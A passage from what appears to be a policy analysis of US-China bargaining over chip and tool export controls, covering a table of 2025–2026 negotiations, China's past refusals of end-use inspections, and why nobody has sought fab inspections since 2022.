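| Rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Chinese minerals | Relief from American controls and tariffs | A one-year suspension of the ownership rule and lower tariffs | No |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Nothing new | Better communication about AI | A channel for AI incidents | No |
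| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Rented computing power | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Nothing new | Statements on AI safety | "Minimum guardrails" and a pledge on military AI | No |

China has clearly refused inspections twice, obstructing end-use checks before 2004 and again for about two years before October 2022. It relented both times, first in return for a promise of easier trade and then under a threat to individual companies. In a third case, the reviews of 2007–08, China was still negotiating over the US request when GAO reported.

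Nobody is known to have asked for inspectors in the larger disputes since 2022. The United States used its leverage for other things, such as slowing China down, raising money and getting magnets. Critics therefore cannot say that China has refused inspections throughout four years of chip and tool controls, and supporters still have no example of the tool monopoly getting an inspector into an advanced fab.

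American officials may have kept quiet because they expected China to say no, in which case their silence would slightly support the critics' view. But most of them also wanted the controls for their own sake and had little reason to offer them as a concession. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, because officials would have kept quiet in either case.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce expires on 10 January and the mineral suspension on 27 January, so the two governments will soon have to bargain over export controls again. Neither has publicly proposed adding fab inspections to the agenda.
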